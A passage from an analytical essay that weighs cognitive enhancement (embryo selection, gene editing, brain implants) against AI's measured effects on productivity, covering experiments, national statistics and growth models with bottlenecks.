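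Two proposals would make the gains much larger. One is to make eggs from ordinary body cells, so that a couple could choose among a hundred embryos instead of a handful. At an r of 0.45, the expected gain would be 12 IQ points. The other, iterated embryo selection, would turn stem cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine those to make more embryos, and repeat. Several generations of selection would fit into a few years, and in theory IQ could rise by several standard deviations. Scientists have made eggs from body cells in mice, but nobody has had a child this way. A gain that large would also require a score tested on ordinary people to still work for combinations of genes far outside the normal range.

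### Gene editing and brain implants

Tsvi, who writes on the forum LessWrong, divides the more ambitious proposals into two kinds. Some, such as running a copy of a brain on a computer, require scientists to work out for themselves what makes a brain intelligent. Others copy what nature has already produced, by finding which genetic variants are more common in intelligent people. Tsvi also compares the methods in a table, but says the numbers are made up, so they are not evidence of how large the gains would be.

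Gene editing would use the second approach. In 2023 regulators first approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses edited cells. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later jailed him. No one has shown that editing can raise a person's intelligence. Sickle cell disease comes from a fault in one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants is responsible. Scientists would have to make hundreds of correct edits without damaging the rest of the DNA.

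Editing an adult's brain would be even harder. Tsvi lists the main problems: the editing molecules have to reach a large share of the brain's cells, they can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effect while the brain is growing.

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from nerve cells and send them to a machine. People with paralysis have used implanted electrodes to move a cursor, type and speak through a computer. These implants restore abilities that injury or disease took away. None has made a healthy person better at reasoning, and adding memory or computing power directly to the brain is still only a proposal. A healthy person can already use a computer with a screen and keyboard, so an implant would have to be enough of an improvement to justify brain surgery.

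## How much has AI raised productivity so far?

AI tools often make a task 15% to 50% faster, a far bigger improvement than any drug has given healthy people. But AI has probably raised US output per hour by only about 1–2% so far. People still spend most of their working time on things that AI doesn't speed up, and they spend some of the time it saves checking its work.

### The first experiments

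Generative AI, which writes text or computer code on request, became widely available when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists soon began testing it on real work. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews the results up to March 2026. The table shows five of the early results.

| Task | Who took part | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing press releases and similar documents | 444 professionals | About 40% less time, and better quality |
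| Answering customers' technical questions | 5,172 support agents at one company | 14–15% more problems solved per hour |
| Programming a simple web server | Software developers | 56% faster |
| Everyday programming at three large companies | Nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more code changes completed |
| Consulting tasks that suited the AI | 758 consultants | 25% faster, and 40% better quality |

The time saving for writing comes from *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026). In most of these studies, researchers randomly chose who could use AI, but the customer-support study was a natural experiment because the company gave its agents the assistant at different times. Inexperienced agents improved by 30–35%, while the best agents hardly improved.

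Quality sometimes fell as speed rose. At the three large companies, the share of developers' code that built successfully fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that some of the extra activity was trial and error. On a task that was too hard for the AI, the consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who worked without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers.

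In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and they took 19% longer when they could. Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster.

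The trial was small, and Domenic Denicola, one of the developers, says its margin of error runs from roughly 2% to 40% slower. Its more lasting lesson is that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, which is a reason to distrust surveys that rely on their estimates.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those developers probably had the most to gain from AI, so without them the trial would understate the benefit. METR (2026) concluded that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping. The 2025 slowdown therefore applies to older tools, and METR has no equally good measurement for newer ones.

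### Do faster tasks lead to better results?

Later studies more often measured what the work achieved. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Imas describes. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. Few innovations both save labour and improve the outcome, though other countries might see different results because Sweden's radiologists are experienced.

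An experiment in Argentina allows a rough comparison between AI and cognitive enhancement. Researchers gave 1,174 adults a business problem and let some of them use an AI assistant. The assistant raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations among people with more education and by 1.24 among those with less. Methylphenidate, the most effective of the drugs tested on healthy adults, improved performance by 0.21. But when participants later worked without the assistant, most of the original gap between more and less educated participants remained, so the AI had done some of the thinking for them without making them much more able.

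In Kenya, 640 small-business owners got either an AI adviser on their phones or an ordinary business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no detectable difference to average revenue or profit. A good answer does little for a shopkeeper who lacks customers or who picks the wrong advice to follow.

As books became easier to produce, the number of new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. The top 1,000 releases each month in a category were better than before, but the top 100 were not. Readers may still benefit a good deal from the wider choice, though by much less than a tripling suggests.

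### What AI systems could do by late 2026

All of these experiments used systems much weaker than those available now. Early tools answered one request at a time, while current ones work as agents, which means they plan a job, carry out many steps and correct some of their own mistakes.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a way to track this improvement. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 5 hours for one Anthropic model and about 12 hours (plausibly 5 to 66) for its successor, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon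 was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

An AI with a 27-hour horizon saves a developer less than 27 hours on a 27-hour task, because the developer has to check the result and redo the whole task if the AI failed. Suppose checking takes 2 hours and the AI has a 50% chance of failure. The developer then spends 2 + 0.5 × 27 = 15.5 hours on average, a saving of 43%. If checking takes 10 hours, the average is 23.5 hours and the saving is only 13%. AI therefore saves the most time where a computer can test the answer automatically, as it often can in programming.

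The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

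Some of the clearest savings are in rewriting large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two, and put the AI bill at about $120,000 (*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from Engineer's Codex). Rewriting suits AI unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, whereas people designing a new product have no such guide.

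Anthropic uses its own systems more intensively than almost any other company. It said in a financial filing, reported by Infobae in October 2026, that Claude wrote more than 90% of its new code in September and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. It also estimated, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

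METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. A doubling is a very large gain for a research organisation, but it is far smaller than the 45-fold increase in code.

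### Proofs as research output

AI now produces mathematical research of the highest quality. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month OpenAI also released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In November, a proof found with AI confirmed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

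Theoretical computer science has changed as quickly. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means some algebraic formulas are impossible to compute efficiently. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the answer the field's most important result of the year so far.

Bostrom imagined a drug that would make every scientist 1% more productive. AI has already raised productivity in pure mathematics by far more than that, but such advances don't necessarily have a large effect on the economy, as another of the year's results shows. Computer scientists had long held the basic assumption that the time needed to search a list for three numbers that add up to zero must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), building on a proof by an Anthropic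 model, showed that it can grow with the length to the power 1.9992 instead. For a list of a billion numbers, that difference alone would save less than 2% of the steps, so the result won't make anyone's computer noticeably faster. Still, mathematical discoveries can become very valuable, often decades later and in ways nobody predicted.

### From faster tasks to a richer country

Economists have a simple formula for turning savings on tasks into a national gain:

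gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

If AI cuts costs by 20% in a tenth of the economy, the country can produce the same output with about 2% fewer resources, so total factor productivity rises by about 2%.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast the gain over ten years. The forecast is now old, but the method is still useful:

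1. AI could affect about 20% of American work, weighted by pay.
2. Using it would be worthwhile for 23% of that work within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work.
3. It would cut labour costs there by 27%, the average of the savings in the writing and customer-support experiments.
4. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so total costs there would fall by about 14.4%.
5. The gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%.

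Acemoglu then reduced this to 0.53%, because the early experiments had used fairly easy tasks.

The same calculation with newer inputs gives a larger answer. Hazan reports that 35.9% of American workers were using generative AI by December 2025. Suppose half now use it, for a quarter of their work, so that AI affects 12.5% of all work. Suppose also that it cuts the time this work takes by 30% before review and correction. A 2026 study by the software company Workday, which Hazan cites, found that reviewing and correcting AI output takes up 37–40% of the time saved, which leaves a saving of about 18%. Labour's share of US output was 53% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The productivity gain is therefore 12.5% × 18% × 53%, or about 1.2%.

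The last row of the table shows what might happen if businesses made full use of the systems available in late 2026. The 30% and 50% figures are assumptions.

| | Share of work affected | Labour saved there | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 forecast | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% over ten years |
| Present use, late 2026 | 12.5% | 18% | 1.2% so far |
| Wide use of late-2026 systems | 30% | 50% | 8%, perhaps over ten years |

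Output per hour would eventually rise by more than these figures, because firms have reason to buy more equipment when each worker gets more done. Once they have bought it, the 1.2% becomes about 2.3% (1.2% divided by labour's share). If each IQ point raises output by 1%, present use of AI is therefore worth about as much as one or two extra IQ points for every worker.

The estimate for present use depends heavily on how much people use AI. In a survey of nearly 6,000 business executives that Imas describes, the average executive used it for 1.5 hours a week. If AI affected 4% of everyone's work, the productivity gain so far would be about 0.4%. The formula also assumes that workers spend the time they save on something equally productive, and it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

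Published forecasts vary just as widely. Hazan reports that Philippe Aghion and co-authors expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Goldman Sachs has projected 1.5. The 8% in the table comes to about 0.8 points a year over ten years, which is the bottom of Aghion's range.

### What the official figures show

Official statistics show healthy productivity growth in the United States and Britain and slower growth in the rest of Europe. The table compares output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 with a year earlier.

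| Economy | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.5% |
| United States (businesses, excluding farms) | 2.1% |
| European Union | 1.1% |
| Euro area | about 0.8% |

The American figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. News reports often give 3.6% for the same quarter, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the annual comparison, 2.1%, is a better guide.

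American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. As a result, it is almost 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. The economist Jason Furman had doubted that AI was visible in national data, but he changed his mind in early 2026, partly because of this faster growth and partly because studies of individual businesses pointed the same way. Imas changed his view at about the same time.

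AI can't explain all of that 5%, because almost three years of the period came before ChatGPT. Annual productivity growth has also slowed from the 2.8% in Furman's figures for the year to the end of 2025, even though AI systems have become far more capable since then. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whom Hazan cites, estimated that productivity rose about 1.9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend in the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. An AI effect of 1–2% is consistent with that estimate, but so are several other explanations.

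Economists told Marketplace (*What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026) that hiring had been weak and that total hours were growing more slowly than in earlier years. If companies are hiring fewer people because AI does the work, the rise in output per hour is an effect of AI, but if they are just being cautious, the rise may not last.

Britain's productivity figures depend heavily on how hours worked are counted. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that the Office for National Statistics has just changed its method. Output per hour is 8.8% above its 2019 level by the new method and 3.4% above it by the old one, using the same output figures. This gap of more than 5 points is larger than any reasonable estimate of AI's effect so far. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles also note a suggestion in the Financial Times that AI may have contributed to Britain's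 recent growth, but this can't be confirmed from the national figures.

Productivity growth in the European Union is picking up from a low level. Output per hour rose by 0.4% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 and by 0.8% in the year to the second, according to The Brussels Times' *EU labour productivity rises, but gaps widen across member states* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Produtividade do trabalho na UE cresce 1,1% no 3.º trimestre* (2026) gives 1.1% for the third. Individual countries ranged from a rise of 6.7% in Estonia to a fall of 1.4% in Romania, so factors other than AI must matter a good deal. The euro area figure in the table is output growth (1.3%) minus growth in hours worked (0.5%), both from Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026).

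### What companies report

Studies of companies come closer to isolating the effect of AI, but they disagree. In the survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, about 70% of firms were using AI. More than 80% said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

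A study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024 was more encouraging. Imas reports that it found a 4% rise in labour productivity among firms that adopted AI, with no sign of job losses. Well-run companies tend to adopt new technology early, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would mistake some effects of good management for effects of AI. To reduce this bias, the researchers matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption to predict which European firms would adopt. That method is reasonable but fails if the industries that took up AI fastest were also improving for other reasons.

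The two results can be reconciled. If firms that produce half of a country's output each become 4% more productive, national productivity rises by 2%. Many executives would not notice a 4% gain spread over several years, because sales per employee can change by more than that in one good or bad season. People can also misjudge whether AI makes them faster or slower, as the developers in METR's trial did.

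### Why national gains arrive late

Adoption is still shallow. Hazan reports that 20% of European firms use AI, more than twice the share two years earlier. The share is 52% among large firms and 17% among small ones, and a firm counts as a user even if only a few of its staff use it. Only 36% of workers in a Boston Consulting Group survey felt properly trained to use AI.

Jobs also contain many tasks. Suppose a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest in meetings, planning and reviewing colleagues' work. If AI halves the time spent writing code, the developer saves 15% of the week and can produce about 18% more. Even if writing code took no time, the gain could not exceed 43%. The gain might be smaller in practice, because colleagues would have more code to review.

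Getting past this limit usually means reorganising the work, which takes much longer than buying software. Electric motors became available in the 1880s but did not clearly raise American productivity until the 1920s. Steam-powered factories had several floors of machines, all driven by one central shaft. The large gains came when owners built single-storey factories and gave the machines their own motors. Personal computers spread through offices from the late 1970s, but the surge in annual productivity growth, from 1.4% to 2.7%, came between 1995 and 2005.

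Reorganising can even make productivity look worse at first. If a company moves 3% of its staff time from serving customers to redesigning its procedures around AI, its output falls while its hours stay the same. The new procedures are a valuable asset that statisticians mostly don't count. When they start to raise output, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It is a plausible account of what is happening now, but it is hard to disprove because weak figures today fit it as well as strong ones would.

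### The case for a modest gain

The work AI does best is a small part of the economy. Imas describes a study which found that computing and mathematical jobs dominate the tests developers use to improve AI agents, although these jobs make up only 7.6% of American employment. Suppose AI did all of that work for free and changed nothing else. By the formula, total factor productivity would rise by 7.6% × 53%, or about 4%. The true figure would be somewhat higher because these jobs pay well, but it would still be a one-time gain equal to a few years of ordinary growth.

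AI is also weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train AI partly by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct. For example, a manager may wait years to learn whether they chose the right product to develop.

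The productivity surge from computers and the internet gives another reason for caution. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, whom Hazan cites, points out that it lasted barely a decade and was largely confined to the United States. This shows that a technology can stop adding much to growth even when it is used everywhere.

These are good reasons to doubt the highest forecasts, but the lowest are doubtful too. Acemoglu's savings came from experiments in which a person used a chatbot for help, and agents now complete some whole projects with little help. The Remote Labor Index also covers design, video and other work outside programming, so the improvement from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year reflects more than progress in software. For the gain over ten years to be as small as 0.66%, AI use would have to stop growing at roughly its present level, and businesses would have to leave most of what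 AI can already do unused.

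## Is growth limited more by intelligence or by tools and other inputs?

AI systems became far more capable during 2026, but American output per hour grew by only about 2%. If intelligence were the main limit on growth, output should perhaps have risen faster. Several economists think that machines, energy, experiments and politics also limit growth. If they are right, these limits could greatly reduce what vast amounts of machine intelligence can achieve, but they make little difference to the value of a few extra IQ points.

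### One limit or many?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding sets out two simple models of growth. In one, individual cognitive ability is by far the main limit. Under this model, the limit disappears once machines surpass people at enough mental skills, and the economy could then double in months or even weeks. Vinding thinks Bostrom's views are close to this model.

In the many-limits model, which Vinding favours, cognitive ability is one of several limits on growth, along with scientific instruments, energy, machines and institutions. The tools people already have largely determine which tools they can build next. Even if machines outdid people at every mental task, growth in this model would continue at roughly its usual pace, because better thinking does not by itself produce more steel or electricity.

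Vinding concludes that people escaped economic stagnation mostly by improving their tools and shared knowledge. The main evidence is that human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, while economic growth has risen from almost nothing to modern rates. Some groups who lived more than 20,000 years ago may even have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average.

This shows that tools drove growth, but not that extra ability would add little. Suppose output equals ability multiplied by tools. If tools become a thousand times better while ability stays the same, output rises a thousandfold, and tools account for all of the increase. But 10% more ability would have raised output by 10% at any time, and that gain would be a thousand times larger at the end than at the start. History would look just as Vinding describes if ability and tools are what economists call complements, meaning that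 more of one makes the other more useful. The number of brains has also grown more than a thousandfold, so the total amount of thinking did not stay constant.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) test the role of tools over a shorter period. They divide the work of American businesses into tasks and estimate when machines took over each one. They estimate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, but machines and workers had still improved as they did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from moving work from people to machines, which improve much faster.

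The 87% is a rough figure because Jones and Tonetti got their history of automation by asking ChatGPT about each task, a measurement they call "heroic". People also had to invent the machines, so the result does not show how much growth ultimately depended on ability.

### Which of Vinding's forecasts have failed?

In a 2023 appendix, last updated in 2024, Vinding argued that rising computing costs, slow memory chips and a shortage of training data would probably each slow the growth of AI capabilities within a few years. He cited an estimate that companies would use up nearly all high-quality text before 2026.

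That forecast is now out of date. The time horizons of the best public AI systems have kept doubling every few months, and those systems now learn from attempting problems as well as from text that people have written.

His economic forecasts have done better. He gave a less than 10% chance that US or world output would more than double by 2027. He also noted that world growth had slowed from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, while computers far surpassed people at arithmetic and memory. Slower population growth explains part of that decline, so the decline is weak evidence that computing adds little to growth.

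The many-limits model predicts fast progress in AI alongside ordinary economic growth. But the single-limit model could produce the same pattern for a few years if firms need time to reorganise their work.

### What happens when only intelligence increases?

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) express the idea of many limits as an equation. They separate intelligence tasks, which people or AI can do through a computer, from physical tasks, which need a body or a machine on site. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player who, even with an infinitely clever brain, could not reach a ball that is too far away.

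Their equation for the economy's output is:

output = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- P is the physical input and I is the intelligence input.
- τ (tau) is the weight of the physical input, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the "elasticity of substitution", which is 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity below 1 means that the inputs are poor substitutes.

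For example, suppose both inputs start at 1, τ is 0.5 and ρ is −1, which makes the elasticity 0.5. Output is then 1. If intelligence doubles, I^ρ falls to 0.5 and the bracket falls to 0.75, so output rises by only a third, to 1/0.75, or 1.33. Even unlimited intelligence would only double output, because the bracket can't fall below 0.5.

The table shows how much output rises if intelligence increases and the physical input stays the same, with equal weights.

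| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the intelligence | Ten times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 216% | no limit |
| 0.6 | 36% | 111% | 183% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 34% | 35% |

The elasticity matters far more for large gains in intelligence than for small ones. A 1% rise in intelligence raises output by about 0.5% in every row.

Kording and Marinescu use a baseline of 0.6 for the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Nobody has measured this elasticity, so they borrow a figure for how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. If the true elasticity is above 1, output can grow without limit as intelligence increases.

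Even with an elasticity of 0.6, output could grow several-fold before extra intelligence stopped raising it. Under Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, unlimited AI would eventually raise output to about six times its level in an economy where AI does 14% of intelligence tasks, their rough estimate for 2018. The baseline gives the physical input a weight of only 0.2, a value they chose for illustration.

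The evidence offered for diminishing returns to intelligence is of mixed quality. One example is a famous American study of gifted children that tested two future Nobel laureates and rejected them because their IQs were too low. This shows that a test can miss exceptional people, but it doesn't show that extra intelligence adds little. A better example is the spread of computers and the internet, which never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth despite huge falls in the price of computing.

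The ceiling also exists only if the physical input stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu argue that this input grows slowly compared with AI. The price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, whereas the price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. But a reader of Kording's article objected that robots may be limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. In that case, better AI would increase the physical input too.

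### Bottlenecks in research

Research has bottlenecks of its own. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, splits the research effort in the idea production function into many tasks:

yearly progress = c × Z^φ × [average of r^θ across all tasks]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as life expectancy, and r is the amount of work done on each task. As before, c sets the units and φ describes how past progress affects further progress. θ (theta) is the strength of the bottlenecks. When θ is negative, the tasks with the least work done hold back the whole project. A study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields estimated θ at about −1 in the typical field, although it compared teams of people rather than people and machines.

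Suppose machines become infinitely good at the research tasks they already do, and the budget stays the same. Progress initially speeds up by a factor of:

(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here, s is the share of research spending that goes on things other than staff, about a third. If θ is −1, then b is 0.5 and research goes (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25, times as fast. But telescopes and laboratory equipment do much of the non-staff work, and a cleverer computer can't replace them. If AI does only half of that work, research goes 1.44 times as fast.

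Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely capable AI, the results are:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Benjamin Jones therefore expects AI's effects to differ greatly between fields. Pure mathematics consists almost entirely of thinking, but drug development also needs experiments and clinical trials. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 fit that prediction, but Jones points out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not by itself greatly sped up the search for new drugs.

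Someone also has to decide what to investigate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

In their 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. Clancy imagines that machines do half of all research tasks instantly. If the scientists they replace remain idle, research goes no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. But if those scientists retrain and share the remaining work, research goes twice as fast. Clancy thinks something like this has been happening for a century. Machines kept taking over tasks, people moved to the remaining ones, and American growth stayed at about 2% a year because discoveries were also becoming harder.

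Besiroglu replies that companies can multiply AI workers much faster than they could earlier machines. He estimates that if AI could do three-quarters of all tasks, ten times as many AI workers might have the same effect as doubling every human input. Bottlenecks also raise the price of whatever is scarce, which gives investors a reason to remove them. Clancy answers that investors had the same reason throughout the twentieth century, yet growth did not accelerate.

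AI companies face bottlenecks in their own research too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks. An AI researcher may think of an experiment quickly but then have to wait for enough chips to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that progress will keep accelerating only if companies make AI more efficient to run as well as more capable, so that the same chips can support more AI researchers.

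### How long could the bottlenecks last?

Bottlenecks can keep growth near its usual rate for decades and then disappear. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and average incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

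In the simulation where machines of every kind start improving as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so something outside the model would have to limit growth at that point. Recent American growth looks much more like the slower simulation.

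In that slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything, so past growth rates cannot show which of Vinding's models is right about the long run. Many limits could hold back growth for most of this century, and growth could still become explosive once machines removed the last of them.

### Politics and physical trial and error

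In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that a lack of cognitive ability is not the binding constraint on growth. He says growth depends on making physical objects, which designers get right by building them, watching them fail and trying again, and that natural resources are also limited.

Many of the obstacles are also political. Fukuyama heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that AI would soon be able to provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. People already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, and staff at the water authority fear for their jobs. In many poor countries, armed gangs make money by reselling water at very high prices.

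Iodised salt supports Fukuyama's argument. It is cheap and has been available for about a century, yet many people still go without it.

But ability and political agreement can both be scarce. A city may need a deal with its water workers and also a better engineer. Designers who can predict which prototypes will fail need to build fewer of them, even if they can never skip testing. The experiments on cooperation suggest that ability may also make agreement easier.

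### Does intelligence itself have a ceiling?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks intelligence may have diminishing returns even without physical bottlenecks. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

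Chollet accepts that even clever people fall somewhat short of the upper limit on intelligence. He also expects machines to have much greater speed and memory, but says people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

Smith suggests why such a limit might exist. No mind can extract more information from data than the data contain, and in chaotic systems a tiny measurement error can ruin a forecast. Nobody knows how close people are to the limit. In mathematics, AI has recently solved problems that the best human minds could not, including the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Chollet's claim is hard to test because he could attribute such results to speed and memory.

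Smith argues that AI could raise output enormously even if Chollet is right. The number of human minds depends on births, but companies can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres. AI can also take in far more information at once than a person can. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No one can write down exactly how Zeiss does this, because the knowledge consists of small tricks used by many employees. Smith thinks AI could learn such tricks from cameras and sensors, then quickly suggest improvements for workers to test. It might also find patterns in nature that are too complicated for any person to understand, much as it has learned to use language.

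Copying an AI is a good answer to Chollet but does not overcome the ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's equation. A million copies and a single, much cleverer AI both add to the intelligence input, and both need physical inputs to be useful. Smith's factory example is a better answer to Kording and Marinescu because the change it describes would make existing machines produce more, but this is still a prediction.

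### What bottlenecks mean for the two routes

The models give little reason to lower the estimated value of an IQ point, even though a smarter population and a more capable AI would both struggle to supply a city with water if nobody would pay for the pipes. If better nutrition increased the intelligence input by 4%, output in the earlier example would rise by about 2% whichever elasticity is right. Estimates based on wages already reflect most of the limits from other inputs, because they come from people who work with existing machines under existing governments. Subtracting more for bottlenecks would count those limits twice.

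Bottlenecks matter much more for AI because companies can multiply it many times over. With an elasticity of 0.6, ten times as much intelligence only slightly more than doubles output. Doubling physical inputs would have raised output by 36% at the start, but it raises output by 72% once intelligence is ten times as plentiful, so firms would have a stronger reason to build robots, laboratories and power stations.

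AI could help design and run that equipment, and so ease the limit on its own contribution to growth. Better nutrition can do this too, but on a much smaller scale. Iron and better food early in life make some workers stronger as well as more able, but they can't increase the number of workers the way factories can increase the number of robots. The size of AI's advantage depends on whether robots mainly lack intelligence, which AI companies can supply quickly, or motors, hands and batteries, which factories have to build.

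## Does AI make human ability more valuable or less?

AI usually helps less able people most when everyone does the same task, so it replaces part of what ability used to contribute. But more able people seem to benefit more when the work involves deciding which of an AI's suggestions to follow. Which effect is larger matters for nutrition programmes, because the children they protect will work in an economy with far more AI.

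### Complements and substitutes

A hypothetical clerk answers 10 letters an hour and would answer 11 with a few more IQ points. The table uses invented numbers to show what those points are worth once the clerk has an AI assistant.

| What the assistant does | Letters per hour | With higher ability | Value of the extra ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 11 | 1 letter (10%) |
| Doubles whatever the clerk can do | 20 | 22 | 2 letters (10%) |
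| Answers 10 letters an hour by itself | 20 | 21 | 1 letter (5%) |
| Produces 20 letters an hour for any clerk | 20 | 20 | Nothing |

An assistant that doubles the clerk's output from 10 letters to 20 complements ability, because it also doubles the gain from higher ability. If AI works like that, the two routes reinforce each other. Higher ability alone adds 1 letter and AI alone adds 10, but together they add 12. An assistant that produces 20 letters for anyone substitutes for ability. The two routes then compete, because together they add only 10 letters, the same as AI alone.

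The percentage value of ability can also fall while its absolute value stays the same, as it does when the assistant answers 10 letters by itself. Estimates of an IQ point's value are percentages, so AI could shrink them without making able people less useful.

AI can substitute for ability and still help the worker, as when a clerk of ordinary ability gets twice as much done. Brynjolfsson (2022) instead considers whether AI substitutes for the worker. He argues that people keep their bargaining power when AI lets them do new things, but lose it when AI copies what they already do. The clerk doesn't benefit from higher output if the employer no longer needs a clerk.

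### Who has gained so far?

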